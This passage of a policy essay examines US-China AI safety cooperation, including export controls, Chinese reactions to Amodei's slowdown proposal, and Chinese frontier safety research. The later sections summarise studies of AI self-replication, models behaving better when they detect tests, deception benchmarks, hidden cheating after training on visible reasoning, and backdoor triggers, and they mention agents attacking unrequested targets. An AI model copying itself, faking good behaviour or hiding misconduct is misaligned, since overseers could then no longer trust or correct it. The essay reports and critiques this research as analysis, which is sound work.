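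Remler's own evidence partly supports that kind of contact. If refusal rates recovered after outsiders published the failures, Chinese developers respond to outside testing, and that makes people elsewhere safer. The benefit is limited because users can train the refusals out of an open-weight model. Tests that persuade a developer to hold back a dangerous model would do more good. But Remler worries more about the Chinese state using AI for surveillance or war, which no exchange of safety methods would stop.

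### Safety methods that make models more useful

Even narrow technical help could strengthen a rival, because some safety methods also improve performance. Bucknall and colleagues call such gains "capability externalities" and point out that safety work can also make a system fit for new uses without making it more intelligent.

That possibility should worry anyone who shares Remler's concerns. *Red Lines* lists several obstacles to the use of AI in military command, including the need to establish trust in the systems and manage the ways they fail. Much safety research tries to solve these problems. A method that made an AI agent reliably follow its operator's instructions would be as useful in a Chinese command post as in a Chinese hospital. Remler does not make this connection, but it is probably the best reason to be careful even with research that looks purely defensive.

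Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, expect any partnership to pass technology to China. In *Cooperate or Compete?* (Force Distance Times, 2024), they cite a 2006 agreement that put a reactor from the American company Westinghouse at the centre of China's nuclear programme. They write that over the next decade entities tied to the Chinese government stole technical and design data from Westinghouse, and that by 2020 China had a state-owned competitor.

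The comparison shows why companies should protect their designs, but it applies poorly to safety research. Westinghouse had come to provide reactor technology, whereas researchers can discuss how to test a model without handing over its weights or training code. Chinese developers also have better ways to catch up than a workshop on safety testing, which would probably help them little. Remler himself says they have stayed within 3 to 12 months of the American frontier with the help of distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

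Sheehan would weigh the safety a technique adds against the capability it adds. He also doubts that knowledge will always flow towards China. He argues that Chinese researchers have been inventive with far less computing power and may make the next breakthrough in testing or safeguards. If the United States had cut off contact by then, it might learn of the breakthrough late.

The argument about capability, if applied strictly, would also count against publishing research, since a Chinese laboratory can read a Western paper without attending a meeting. Bucknall and colleagues accept that some research may be too risky to do even alone, but they judge verification research comparatively safe to share. The argument is a good reason to exclude some topics from an exchange, but a weak reason to refuse any exchange.

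### Safety talks and export controls

Talks could also help China without passing on any research, if Beijing used them to win access to American technology. Graylin returned from WAIC with a ranked list of what his Chinese contacts wanted from Washington. Their most frequent request was for Washington to remove companies from its sanctions and export-control lists, which they presented as an easy way to show good faith. Alibaba and Tencent were lobbying for this. Huawei was not part of the request because it has accepted that it will stay on the lists. Graylin's contacts also wanted access to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

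Graylin sets out the sceptical case before answering it. Sceptics argue that Beijing gives up little with each offer, while Washington could lose a good deal. Taking a Chinese company off a list gives it real capability, and America gets only goodwill in return. Safety talks could also lend legitimacy to China's content rules.

De la Bruyère and Picarsic had predicted such a trade in Force Distance Times two years earlier. They expected Beijing to offer "purported cooperation on AI safety" in return for looser technology restrictions, sign agreements that held America back, break them and then demand more concessions for complying in future. They cite China's conduct on North Korean sanctions and its climate pledges as evidence of bad faith. Their argument comes closest to an objection to all cooperation, because choosing safer topics would not stop a partner from acting in bad faith. But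 they also write that cooperation "should be earned", which leaves China a way to qualify.

Graylin thinks the sceptics are "right about motive but wrong about consequence". He judges an arrangement by whether it improves on the present situation and gives each side something new that it can check, not by whether it requires a sacrifice from Beijing. He thinks that a shared vocabulary for incidents, a jointly recognised set of tests and removing a few companies from the lists on a conditional trial basis would all meet this standard.

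The first two probably would, because they need little trust and transfer no chips. The trial removal is harder to defend. Graylin calls it reversible, and Washington could put a company back on a list, but it could not take back what the company had learned or built in the meantime. His own account suggests this would matter, since he reports that Chinese developers still train their best models largely on advanced foreign chips they access through partners abroad.

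In *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, MacCarthy (2026) thinks America has less to lose. He argues that Beijing does not want to depend on American chips and that the controls only speed up its drive for self-sufficiency. That may describe China's long-term plan, but it is hard to reconcile with what Graylin's contacts asked for.

Sheehan would avoid the danger by keeping chips out of the safety talks. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, would instead use the threat of trade limits to press China into a mutual agreement on the pace of AI development. He argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Salib's approach could achieve more than Sheehan's, but it would make safety part of the kind of bargaining that the sceptics fear.

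So far, the talks have brought China little relief from US technology restrictions. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that in September 2026 the two governments proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. This is close to the kind of arrangement Graylin favours. But in November Washington widened its technology restrictions only days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to the Chinese account of the meeting, reported in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), both sides still pledged more cooperation on AI.

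The sceptics may still turn out to be right. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told the same outlet that China needed to stop the "spiral of additional export controls" and should negotiate "night and day" with friendly members of Trump's team. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), from early December, describes American policy as still divided between making deals with China and strictly enforcing the controls, with a middle path the most likely outcome.

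## Chinese objections to safety agendas led from the West

Many Chinese officials, academics and engineers suspect that Western calls for AI safety are a way of holding China back. They gave their reasons most fully in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the AI industry to slow down.

### The slowdown proposal

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, which could leave safety work behind. And the agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He did not want to halt progress, but he thought an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps, not necessarily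 in this order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The essay also called for measures against China. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, quotes Amodei's request that Washington "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He also wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside the country, and believed such measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". The state-run Global Times quotes that line in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted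 AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) and counts 12 mentions of China in the essay.

Two days after the essay appeared, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The commerce ministry saw further proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI".

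The Global Times set out the reasoning in a Chinese-language commentary, which Beijing Daily also ran as *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), roughly "Targeting China's AI! America's 'tech right' serves up a Cold War playbook". The writer said the proposal looked like a call to end *neijuan* (内卷, ruinous competition) but was full of clauses for containing China. In the writer's reading, America would first cut off China's access to technology to open a gap, and only then seek a mutual slowdown, with conditions. The writer agreed that loss of control over AI is a problem for all of humanity, but argued that excluding China from the industry would make such a loss more likely.

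The experts the Global Times interviewed suspected a commercial motive. Xiao Qian said Amodei wanted to protect his company from Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said that a company whose technology seems to decide the future of civilisation becomes "strategic infrastructure", which raises its valuation. Some American critics were just as suspicious. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public.

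Critics are right that the plan protects an American lead. Amodei wrote that pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI". The charge that safety is only a pretext is weaker, because a company that merely wanted to hold China back could have lobbied for chip controls, as Anthropic already did, without offering to slow down or letting outsiders watch it work. Amodei's two aims also fit together, because the further ahead American companies are, the longer they can slow down before a Chinese company overtakes them.

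But Chinese officials cannot tell from an essay which aim comes first, and they could see that only half of the plan, the chip restrictions, was already American policy. Trump dismissed the other half, a slowdown, by saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". On chips, the private essay nearly matched White House policy, and Stan notes that the commerce ministry treated the essay as though it were White House policy.

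An American pause would be more convincing. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume development and look for ways to slow China down. Amodei rejected a pause in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Beijing would therefore face attempts to contain it from the start under Amodei's plan, and under Lifland's if talks failed.

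### Banned users and copied models

Chinese engineers had reasons to distrust Anthropic before it called for a slowdown. In September 2025, the company extended its ban on users in China to majority Chinese-owned companies worldwide. Chhabra (2025), who testified for Anthropic before a US Senate committee that December, said no other frontier developer had gone so far.

The rule depends on who owns a company, so good conduct makes no difference. It treats a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore that wants Anthropic's Claude models for safety research the same as one that wants them for weapons design. Anthropic's defenders can point to Chinese companies' legal duty to assist the intelligence services, which also worries Remler. That duty is a serious reason for caution, but the rule still gives Chinese researchers no way to earn access.

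American companies and agencies also accuse Chinese developers of getting round such limits through distillation. In a paper with two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic urged Washington to disrupt distillation and tighten chip controls so that democracies could secure "a commanding lead". According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, the company said Chinese laboratories had stayed close to the frontier by obtaining American computing power through smuggling and foreign data centres, and by using thousands of fake accounts to collect the outputs of American models. Days before Amodei's essay, the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation.

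ABC News reports that China's commerce ministry called the American claims groundless, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry". The technique is common, as the ministry says, and a developer can distil its own models without deceiving anyone, but the American complaint is about taking a competitor's outputs under false names. Distillation also raises a safety concern because it can pass on a model's abilities without its safeguards.

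The accusation probably also offends Chinese engineers because, if smuggled chips and copied outputs explain why Chinese models are so good, the engineers deserve little credit for building them.

### Too few chips for testing

Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, described Beijing's question about American policy: if Washington wants help with frontier safety while it restricts access to advanced computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" The people at WAIC who spoke to Graylin complained more specifically that developers who are short of computing power test their models less thoroughly.

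Chinese developers are short of chips. The Decoder cites an analysis, also used in an Anthropic paper, that puts Huawei's total computing capacity at four percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and two percent in 2027. Safety tests compete for chips with training and paying customers. Testing an AI agent, which may work on a task for hours, takes much more computing power than testing a model on a list of questions. Amodei's proposal would worsen the shortage by also cutting off remote access to foreign data centres.

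However, a laboratory with more chips might simply use them to train a larger model. Chinese developers have found enough computing power to come within months of the frontier, so how much they leave for testing is partly their choice. Chips are not the whole problem either, since the refusal rates Remler reported for Tencent and ByteDance recovered once bad benchmark results became public. Attention seems to have mattered more than hardware in those cases, although refusal tests need much less computing power than long agent tests.

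A Chinese developer could strengthen the complaint by publishing how much computing power it uses for safety tests and which tests it had to skip. The US government could then respond without selling any chips, for example by letting Chinese evaluators rent supervised computers for testing only. This would work best for open-weight models, because few companies would put an unreleased model on a rival country's computers.

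### "Open and cheap"

Some Chinese engineers object to a few companies controlling the most powerful AI, whichever companies they are. Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes the low-level code that makes chips run models efficiently, argued this in a blog post soon after Amodei's essay. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates much of the post. Liu imagined two extreme futures, one communist and the other like the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, where a tiny minority has the best AI and everyone else has much weaker versions. To avoid the second, he wanted frontier AI "supplied to everyone, in an open and cheap way". He trusted neither OpenAI nor Anthropic to do this, and said that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

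The post drew more than 100,000 views in two days, according to the Korean news report *中 딥시크 개발자 "엔트로픽 AI 장악은 히틀러가 원폭 선점하는 격"* (Park, 2026). Liu then wrote that he had not set out to discuss Anthropic's unpopularity and that the views were his own. DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked him to remove it.

Liu expects AI to match him at his own job within a year, and he describes an arms race in which everyone is "fixated on destroying themselves". He stays in the race because other companies would build the same models without him. Amodei makes a similar case for building AI, arguing that if Anthropic and others held back, the technology could end up in the hands of authoritarian powers.

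Zhang distinguishes two kinds of distrust. Political analysts in Beijing look for business interests or a coordinated plot behind American statements, and often miss how sincerely Americans like Amodei hold their beliefs. Chinese technologists used to think they shared their American colleagues' hopes for the technology, and are now furious to discover that some of those colleagues believe they are fighting a new Cold War. Zhang relies mostly on online comments and conversations, which are better evidence of the mood among people who post than of the views of Chinese researchers in general.

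Censored translations may have added to the shock. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* describes how a major Chinese financial news provider translated almost all of an earlier Amodei essay but left out the paragraph that singled out the Communist Party as a threat. Readers of that version would have learned about the risks of AI but not about Amodei's position on China.

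The usual reply to Liu is that criminals can use open weights too. Open weights also do not spread power evenly, because running the largest models takes a lot of expensive hardware. Chinese institutions are already qualifying their support for openness. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping pairs it with a demand for control. DeepSeek now requires separate approval before it releases a model's weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). But none of this answers Liu's worry about concentration. If the strongest models stay closed, a few companies decide who may use them, and Anthropic's ownership rule bars Chinese-owned companies from using its models.

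### Cai Cuihong's conditions

Not everyone who distrusts a Western agenda refuses to cooperate. Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University in Shanghai, wrote in May 2026 that the harder each country seeks security through a technological lead, the less secure both may become. AI Safety in China summarises her three conditions for working together:

- **Reciprocity:** Both sides share incident reports, evaluation methods and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone.
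- **Bounded scope:** The two countries deal with high-risk problems such as cyberattacks, loss of control and AI in nuclear command. Security does not become an excuse to restrict open-source models, cloud services, scientific exchange or the movement of researchers.
- **Openness:** Developing countries take part, so that AI governance does not become a closed club.

Access for testing is not currently reciprocal. The British and American institutes could examine Kimi K3 because Moonshot published its weights, but a Chinese institute cannot download Claude, and Anthropic bars access from China. Amodei's embedded evaluators would make reciprocity harder still. A Chinese company that admitted METR would be letting in Americans, and the US government would be unlikely to let a Chinese inspector work inside Anthropic in return. Sharing incident reports and written testing methods is more realistic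 because neither side would have to let anyone in.

A bounded scope is hard to agree on. Cai wants to protect open-source models from security restrictions, while the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the official talks would aim to keep powerful models from non-state actors. These goals conflict because an open release makes a model available to those actors too. Chinese experts also disagree about her third condition. CICIR's essay, published the same week, gave the leading role to China and the United States.

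### Concern that starts inside China

If foreign demands provoke this much suspicion, Chinese leaders may need reasons of their own to worry about AI. In *How China became climate-pilled*, Chan (2026) argues that China came to act on climate change for reasons of its own. China helped found the UN's climate science panel in 1988 but resisted binding limits for years because rich countries had caused most past emissions. Some Chinese commentators wrote of a "low-carbon conspiracy" to slow China's development. Then twelve government agencies spent four years studying how climate change would affect China. Their 2006 report found that it was already threatening ecosystems and food security. In 2011 the government made clean technology a core part of its five-year plan, and the conspiracy talk stopped, possibly because of censorship.

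Some in China suspect that Western AI safety proposals are meant to slow the country's development. There was a similar suspicion about climate negotiations, but there is more evidence for it in AI. Climate negotiators asked China to cut emissions, and any slower growth was a side effect, whereas Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, openly wants to slow China's progress in AI.

The comparison is weaker on evidence, because researchers could measure droughts in China, while severe harm from frontier AI is still mostly a forecast and the best-known incident began at an American company. Many in Beijing are also confident that the state could respond. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes a possible Chinese answer to a rogue AI: switch it off, shut down the internet and detain those responsible. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman,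 wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that worry Americans. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) quotes him as saying that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace". Still, Sheehan told Thompson that China's leaders judge new evidence about AI without having already decided what to conclude. If he is right, a serious incident inside China could change their views quickly.

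Self-interest also explains much of China's action on climate. Clean energy reduced its dependence on imported oil and gas and gave it a huge export industry. Chan replies that China is also moving away from coal, which it has in abundance, so its leaders must care about the climate itself. This is persuasive evidence that they do, but it does not show that their concern would have been enough without the clean energy industry. AI safety has no industry of that size behind it. The nearest equivalents are probably cyber defence and AI agents reliable enough for businesses to trust.

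Domestic concern did not settle who should act first, either. In 2007, the year after the national assessment, President Hu Jintao still said that developed countries should take the lead in cutting emissions. A Chinese government worried about losing control of AI could likewise say that the United States should slow down first because it is ahead. Its concern might also fade. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that Chinese policy alternates between control and growth, depending on how leaders see the country's technological and economic position. If feeling behind pushes them towards growth, chip controls could make them less interested in safety.

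The most serious difference is time. China took about two decades to go from joining the climate panel to its turning point, whereas Amodei was worried about the next 6 to 12 months. A Chinese assessment of AI risks would be a good idea, but it would have to take less than four years.

*The Western AI safety playbook doesn't transfer to China*, an essay by Jacques Thibodeau on LessWrong, a forum popular with Western safety researchers, makes a related claim in its title. In a November 2026 follow-up, *Trump on superintelligence*, Thibodeau gives his impression that Chinese companies increasingly expect AI to match human abilities but do not yet expect superintelligence, AI far beyond them. Warnings that start from superintelligence would then rest on the premise Chinese developers find least plausible. Thibodeau also reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and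 that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Asking those companies how they will check a model that trains itself might work better, because the question concerns their own plans and does not require them to trust Anthropic.

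## How much frontier safety research China produces, and on what questions

In 2023, an anonymous writer in China told a Western AI safety forum that the country had no AI safety field. The writer said enthusiasts had spent more than five years trying to build one, with little success. The writer knew of only one group, funded entirely by its founder, doing technical alignment work, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Chinese forums on the subject mostly repeated Western ideas in English, and most of their members were expatriates or lived outside China.

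This was too harsh even then. In 2021 Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, two scientists on a committee that advises the government on AI, had published an article on the risks of human-level AI that drew on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Chinese researchers were already publishing several papers a month on the safety of large models. The writer seems to have been looking for people who resembled Western safety researchers, and there were few. Most of the work came from professors who had never joined the forums.

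### Concordia AI's counts

The most widely used figures come from Concordia AI, whose database of Chinese papers on frontier safety starts in April 2023. Concordia AI's May 2024 report gave monthly averages. For later years, EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) cites two monthly figures from Concordia AI's 14 July 2026 edition.

| Period | Papers a month | Kind of figure |
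|---|---|---|
| About April to October 2023 | 6 | Seven-month average |
| The six months to May 2024 | Nearly 15 | Six-month average |
| June 2025 | About 36 | One month |
| April 2026 | 57 | One month |

Output therefore rose more than ninefold in about three years, but the 2023 starting figure of six papers a month is uncertain. Labenz, who looked at the database for The Cognitive Revolution, describes that year's output as a couple of papers a month. Because the starting figure is so small, the rise of nearly 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026 is more informative than any multiple calculated from 2023.

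Under Concordia AI's 2024 rule, a paper counts if Chinese authors contributed substantially and it deals with the safety of frontier models, mostly large general-purpose models and AI models for scientific research. Preprints count, even if they have not been peer reviewed. Concordia AI leaves out military AI and much of what *anquan* also covers, such as protecting model weights and data centres from intruders. It also leaves out studies of smaller models, and accepts that this excludes many relevant papers.

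In other ways the rule is broad. It counts deepfake detection and watermarking of AI-written text under the same heading as misuse in chemistry. The April 2026 count would probably be well below 57 if it included only work on catastrophic misuse and loss of control. Concordia AI publishes its database, so a reader could work out the difference by going through a few months of entries.

The yearly counts are roughly comparable if Concordia AI has kept to that rule, but some of the growth may have little to do with safety. Many Chinese computer scientists moved to large models after 2023. A researcher who had studied how to fool image classifiers could start fooling language models instead, and the new papers would be counted. Monthly counts are also noisy because researchers post preprints in bursts before conference deadlines. However, April 2026 does not look like an outlier, since Labenz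 found 50 to 60 papers a month by the middle of the year.

### Who writes the papers

The 2026 edition lists 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities, according to EconoTimes. Shanghai AI Lab, the best-known producer, co-authored only about one paper in ten.

Concordia AI counted 11 key groups in 2024. It called a group "key" if one of its members was among the last two or three authors, where senior researchers are usually listed, on at least three papers over the preceding year. It had listed 13 groups in October 2023 under an easier standard, and dropped five of them because they had published too little since. A three-paper threshold is easier to meet when everyone publishes more, so the rise from 11 groups to 28 probably overstates how much the field has broadened. A professor can also meet it while spending most of the year on other work, so the list is weak evidence of how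 many people work on safety full-time.

The prominence of universities is normal for China. Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026), which covers an index of AI research in general, reports that universities and public institutes are the main contributors in mainland China, while companies are involved more widely in the United States. It also reports that mainland researchers concentrate on fashionable topics more than researchers anywhere else. If frontier safety is one of those topics, some of the 28 groups may leave the field when the fashion changes. Western researchers follow fashions too, but some Western non-profits exist only to work on AI safety.

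"Chinese" is also a loose label here. The 2024 list included Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company, and ByteDance work by researchers based in the United States.

There is no good Western figure to compare with these. Labenz asked AI models how many safety papers the United States, or the English-speaking world, produces each month, and got a heavily caveated range from 50 to a few hundred. China has already caught up if the true number is near 50, but is several times behind if it is a few hundred. A proper comparison would apply Concordia AI's rule to Western authors and decide how to count joint Chinese-Western papers, which would otherwise count on both sides.

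### What the researchers study

In 2024 the largest group of papers was about alignment. Concordia AI found work on removing dangerous knowledge from models, on whether a model's values stay the same across languages, and on early forms of scalable oversight, where people supervise systems that may become more capable than they are. Other teams attacked models with altered images or planted hidden triggers in shopping agents. Microsoft Research Asia worked with a Chinese university on the misuse of AI in chemistry. There was little interpretability research on frontier models, partly because much interpretability work uses small models, which the database leaves out.

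Evaluations had begun to move beyond toxicity and political content. SALAD-Bench, from Shanghai AI Lab, had more than 200 questions in categories that included biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation. Tianjin University's OpenEval included questions about power-seeking and self-awareness. These tests are easy to run, but a model's answer to a question about seeking power is poor evidence of how it would act as an agent with a goal and access to computer systems.

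Later work focuses more on model behaviour. Concordia AI's newsletter covered late-2025 papers on safer protein-design models and on measuring the risk that agents replicate themselves (*AI Safety in China #23*), and more realistic tests of cyber-offence (*AI Safety in China #24*). In 2026 it described a wave of papers on agents that put their task before safety or disguise misaligned actions (*China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*).

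### Self-replication, faked good behaviour and deception

*Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line*, a Fudan University paper from December 2024, examined whether an AI system could make a working copy of itself without human help. OpenAI and Google had both tested their own models for this and reported the lowest level of risk. The Fudan team followed their approach with two weaker open-weight models. Agents built on Meta's model produced a separate running copy in 50% of trials, and those built on Alibaba's model did so in 90%.

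The title overstates what the experiment showed. The researchers told the agents to replicate and gave them an undefended computer to do it on. An agent escaping from a company's servers would first have to get past security, and would need some reason to try. Palisade Research, an American group, has demonstrated a harder version. Labenz describes its agent, which ran on a Chinese open-weight model, hacking into another server and setting up a copy of itself there.

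Yang Min, dean of computer science at Fudan, worked on the replication study and led *Evaluation Faking* (2025), which examines whether models behave better when they detect that they are being tested. According to *AI Safety in China #21* (2025), the team wrote scenarios that hinted, subtly or openly, that the model was under evaluation, then checked its written reasoning for signs that it had detected this. More capable models were more prone to the behaviour. In the first version of the paper, reasoning models recognised a test 16 percent more often than other models, and models with a simple memory scored 19 percent higher on safety.

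The method detects a model's suspicion that it is being tested only if the model writes it down, so the true rate could be higher. Labenz pairs the paper with work at Anthropic on the same problem. The finding matters to both Chinese and Western testers because a model that recognises their tests will look safer than it is.

*DeceptionBench* (October 2025) tests models in 150 written scenarios from five areas of life, including healthcare and education. Some versions offer the model a reward and others threaten it. *DeceptionBench* found that incentives and pressure made deception worse. Labenz sees in it the influence of Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI agents. The benchmark is new mainly in its range of everyday settings. Its weakness is that a model may treat an invented story as role-play, which is a concern given the Fudan team's earlier findings about models recognising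 tests.

Other Chinese researchers have tried to train models not to deceive. Yang Yaodong of Peking University and Guo Yike of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology were senior authors on a paper describing a method in which a model checks its own reasoning for deceit as it thinks, and training rewards it according to that check. *AI Safety in China #21* reports a 43.8 percent reduction in deceptive behaviour. The team measured this on a benchmark it built, so the result needs an outside test. Training on a model's visible reasoning also has a known danger. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for thinking about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. Someone should check whether the Chinese method has the same side effect.

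The Beijing institute's ForesightSafety Bench, from February 2026, is the broadest of these projects. It covers seven areas of basic safety, as well as robots, scientific research, social and environmental harm, and catastrophic and existential risks. Its designers tested more than 20 leading models and found widespread weaknesses, especially when agents acted on their own. They argue that older evaluations cover too few risks and miss those that come with more capable systems. A benchmark this broad can help find neglected problems, but it cannot examine each one as closely as a long test of a single ability.

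### Looking inside models, and taking things out

The gap in Chinese interpretability research has narrowed since 2024. *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models* (March 2026) opens by arguing that alignment methods often ignore the difference between "surface compliance" and what a model represents internally. A model trained to give acceptable answers could therefore fail in rare situations its training didn't cover. Labenz calls the paper's sentence on this problem a "total LessWrong cultural victory", because Western safety writers have made the same argument for years.

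*SafeSeek*, from the same month, is about safety circuits, the specialised parts of a model behind behaviour such as refusing a harmful request or complying with a jailbreak. The researchers argue that existing ways of finding these circuits generalise poorly because they rely on rules of thumb and measures that suit only one kind of task. The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that Western laboratories did much to establish, and its claimed novelty is a single method for finding all these circuits. Labenz says he has not studied the paper and cannot judge it. The shared vocabulary shows that the researchers have read the Western literature, but it is little evidence of how good their method is.

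In May 2025, researchers at several Chinese institutions proposed a way to remove unsafe knowledge from a model. They first find the neurons that hold useful knowledge and lock them, then train the rest of the model to get worse at producing harmful answers. They claim a three- to fourfold improvement in safety, with a loss of about 0.15 percent in usefulness. A paper published the same month by a team from Hong Kong Polytechnic University and Carnegie Mellon University casts doubt on this approach. The team found that many such methods only suppress the knowledge, and that a little retraining brings it back. Retraining is the test that matters for open-weight models because users can retrain them. *AI Safety in China #21* covers both papers but doesn't mention anyone running the second team's test on the first team's method.

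A different solution is to keep dangerous knowledge in one place from the start. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some parts of the network for any given input. At an event around WAIC in 2026, Labenz saw a slide about confining hazardous abilities to particular experts, which a developer could then switch off or remove. AE Studio and Anthropic had published a similar idea, called GRAM, that month. This approach would be especially useful to Chinese developers because they could release a model's weights without the part that contains knowledge about pathogens.

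The idea may have arrived "independently" in China, as the episode's show notes say, but a paper on the underlying technique had been public since October 2024, and the Chinese team could easily have read it. Labenz could not find a written version of the Chinese work, so nobody outside the team can yet say how well it performs.

Chinese work looks most distinctive in robotics. *When Alignment Fails* (November 2025) attacked vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into movement. Small changes to the inputs made the models fail. In April 2026 the same group published a partial remedy, *STRONG-VLA*, which first trains a model to withstand corrupted inputs and then teaches it the particular task. Much of the resistance survives the second stage. Labenz points out that American groups do similar work, but he found Chinese groups much more focused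 on robotics.

### Zhou Bowen's 45-degree law

China's best-known general idea about frontier safety comes from Zhou Bowen, the director and chief scientist of Shanghai AI Lab. In a 2024 speech at WAIC, Zhou proposed that AI's capability and safety should rise together. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical, ideal progress would follow a 45-degree line. A system below the line has gained capability faster than safety. Labenz thinks Chinese AI is clearly below the line today, and says that people in the Chinese field do not much dispute this.

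The law is only a rule that developers ought to follow. As a measurement, it has the same problem as Sheehan's rule of thumb for sharing techniques, because capability and safety have no common unit. If a laboratory doubles the numbers on its safety scale, a slope of one becomes a slope of two, although the model hasn't changed. Equal progress might not be enough either, because if the harm a model could do grows faster than its capability, a developer could stay on the line and still end up in more danger each year. The law also leaves open whether a developer below the line should speed up safety work or hold back capability, which are very different policies.

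*R²AI: Towards Resistant and Resilient AI in an Evolving World* (September 2025), a position paper with no experiments and with Zhou as last author, tries to explain how safety and capability could rise together. Zhou and colleagues object to adding safeguards after training, because attackers keep finding ways around them. They also doubt that anyone can design a system in advance to be safe against unforeseen dangers. They propose something like an immune system, in which a model would face constant simulated attacks in a "safety wind tunnel" and its defences would develop along with its abilities. "Resistant" refers to known threats, and "resilient" to recovery from new ones.

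The opening paragraph cites *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal by David Dalrymple and others, most of them in the West. It calls for a model of the world, a precise statement of what counts as safe, and a verifier that can prove a system stays within it. Zhou and his co-authors also want to build safety in, but they replace proof with continual adaptation. Adaptation is easier to imagine than proof for systems as messy as language models. An immune system learns from infections that the body survives, so the approach should work for jailbreaks, which come in thousands and do limited damage. It is much less reassuring for a loss of control that might happen only once.

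Shanghai AI Lab has also added thresholds to the 45-degree law, which has none of its own. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) describes the resulting framework of "yellow lines" and "red lines", which the lab applied to about 20 Chinese and Western models in July 2025. No model crossed a red line, but several crossed a yellow line, which is meant as an early warning. Most of these did so for their ability to persuade and manipulate people. These categories are more useful than a slope because a developer can act on them, though the lab chose where to draw the lines.

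### Who cites whom

Chinese safety researchers read Western work. Concordia AI sorts its papers into categories it adapted from Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety. Microsoft Research Asia has tried to improve on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model against written principles. According to *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, by the American think tank IAPS, Shanghai AI Lab's OpenCompass platform includes TruthfulQA, a Western test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

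There is less evidence of Western researchers citing Chinese work. The Center for AI Safety included a ByteDance paper on removing knowledge from models in its list of the best safety papers of 2023. Jack Clark featured the Shanghai study of 20 models prominently in his newsletter, Import AI, and wrote that its findings resembled those of Western laboratories. These are signs of attention, but in neither case did a Western team repeat a Chinese experiment or build on a Chinese method. The clearest Western use of Chinese work may be of the models themselves, as in Palisade's replication test.

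Timing probably explains more of the imbalance than language, which does not matter much because most of these papers are in English. Western groups defined many of the problems first, and later researchers have to cite them. A Western author who finds two similar papers may also cite the one by people they know.

The resemblance between the two literatures is probably a little exaggerated. Labenz chose his examples to show American listeners how familiar the Chinese work would seem, and a different selection would have included more work on robots. Still, he looked for an approach to alignment based on Chinese philosophy and found none. When he asked whether an AI could have a Confucian constitution, a professor told him that "we're all engineers". The researchers he met preferred clear rules and reliable obedience to giving an AI a character of its own. Shanghai AI Lab's FLAMES benchmark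 tests for Chinese values such as harmony, but it doesn't offer a theory of how an AI should acquire them.

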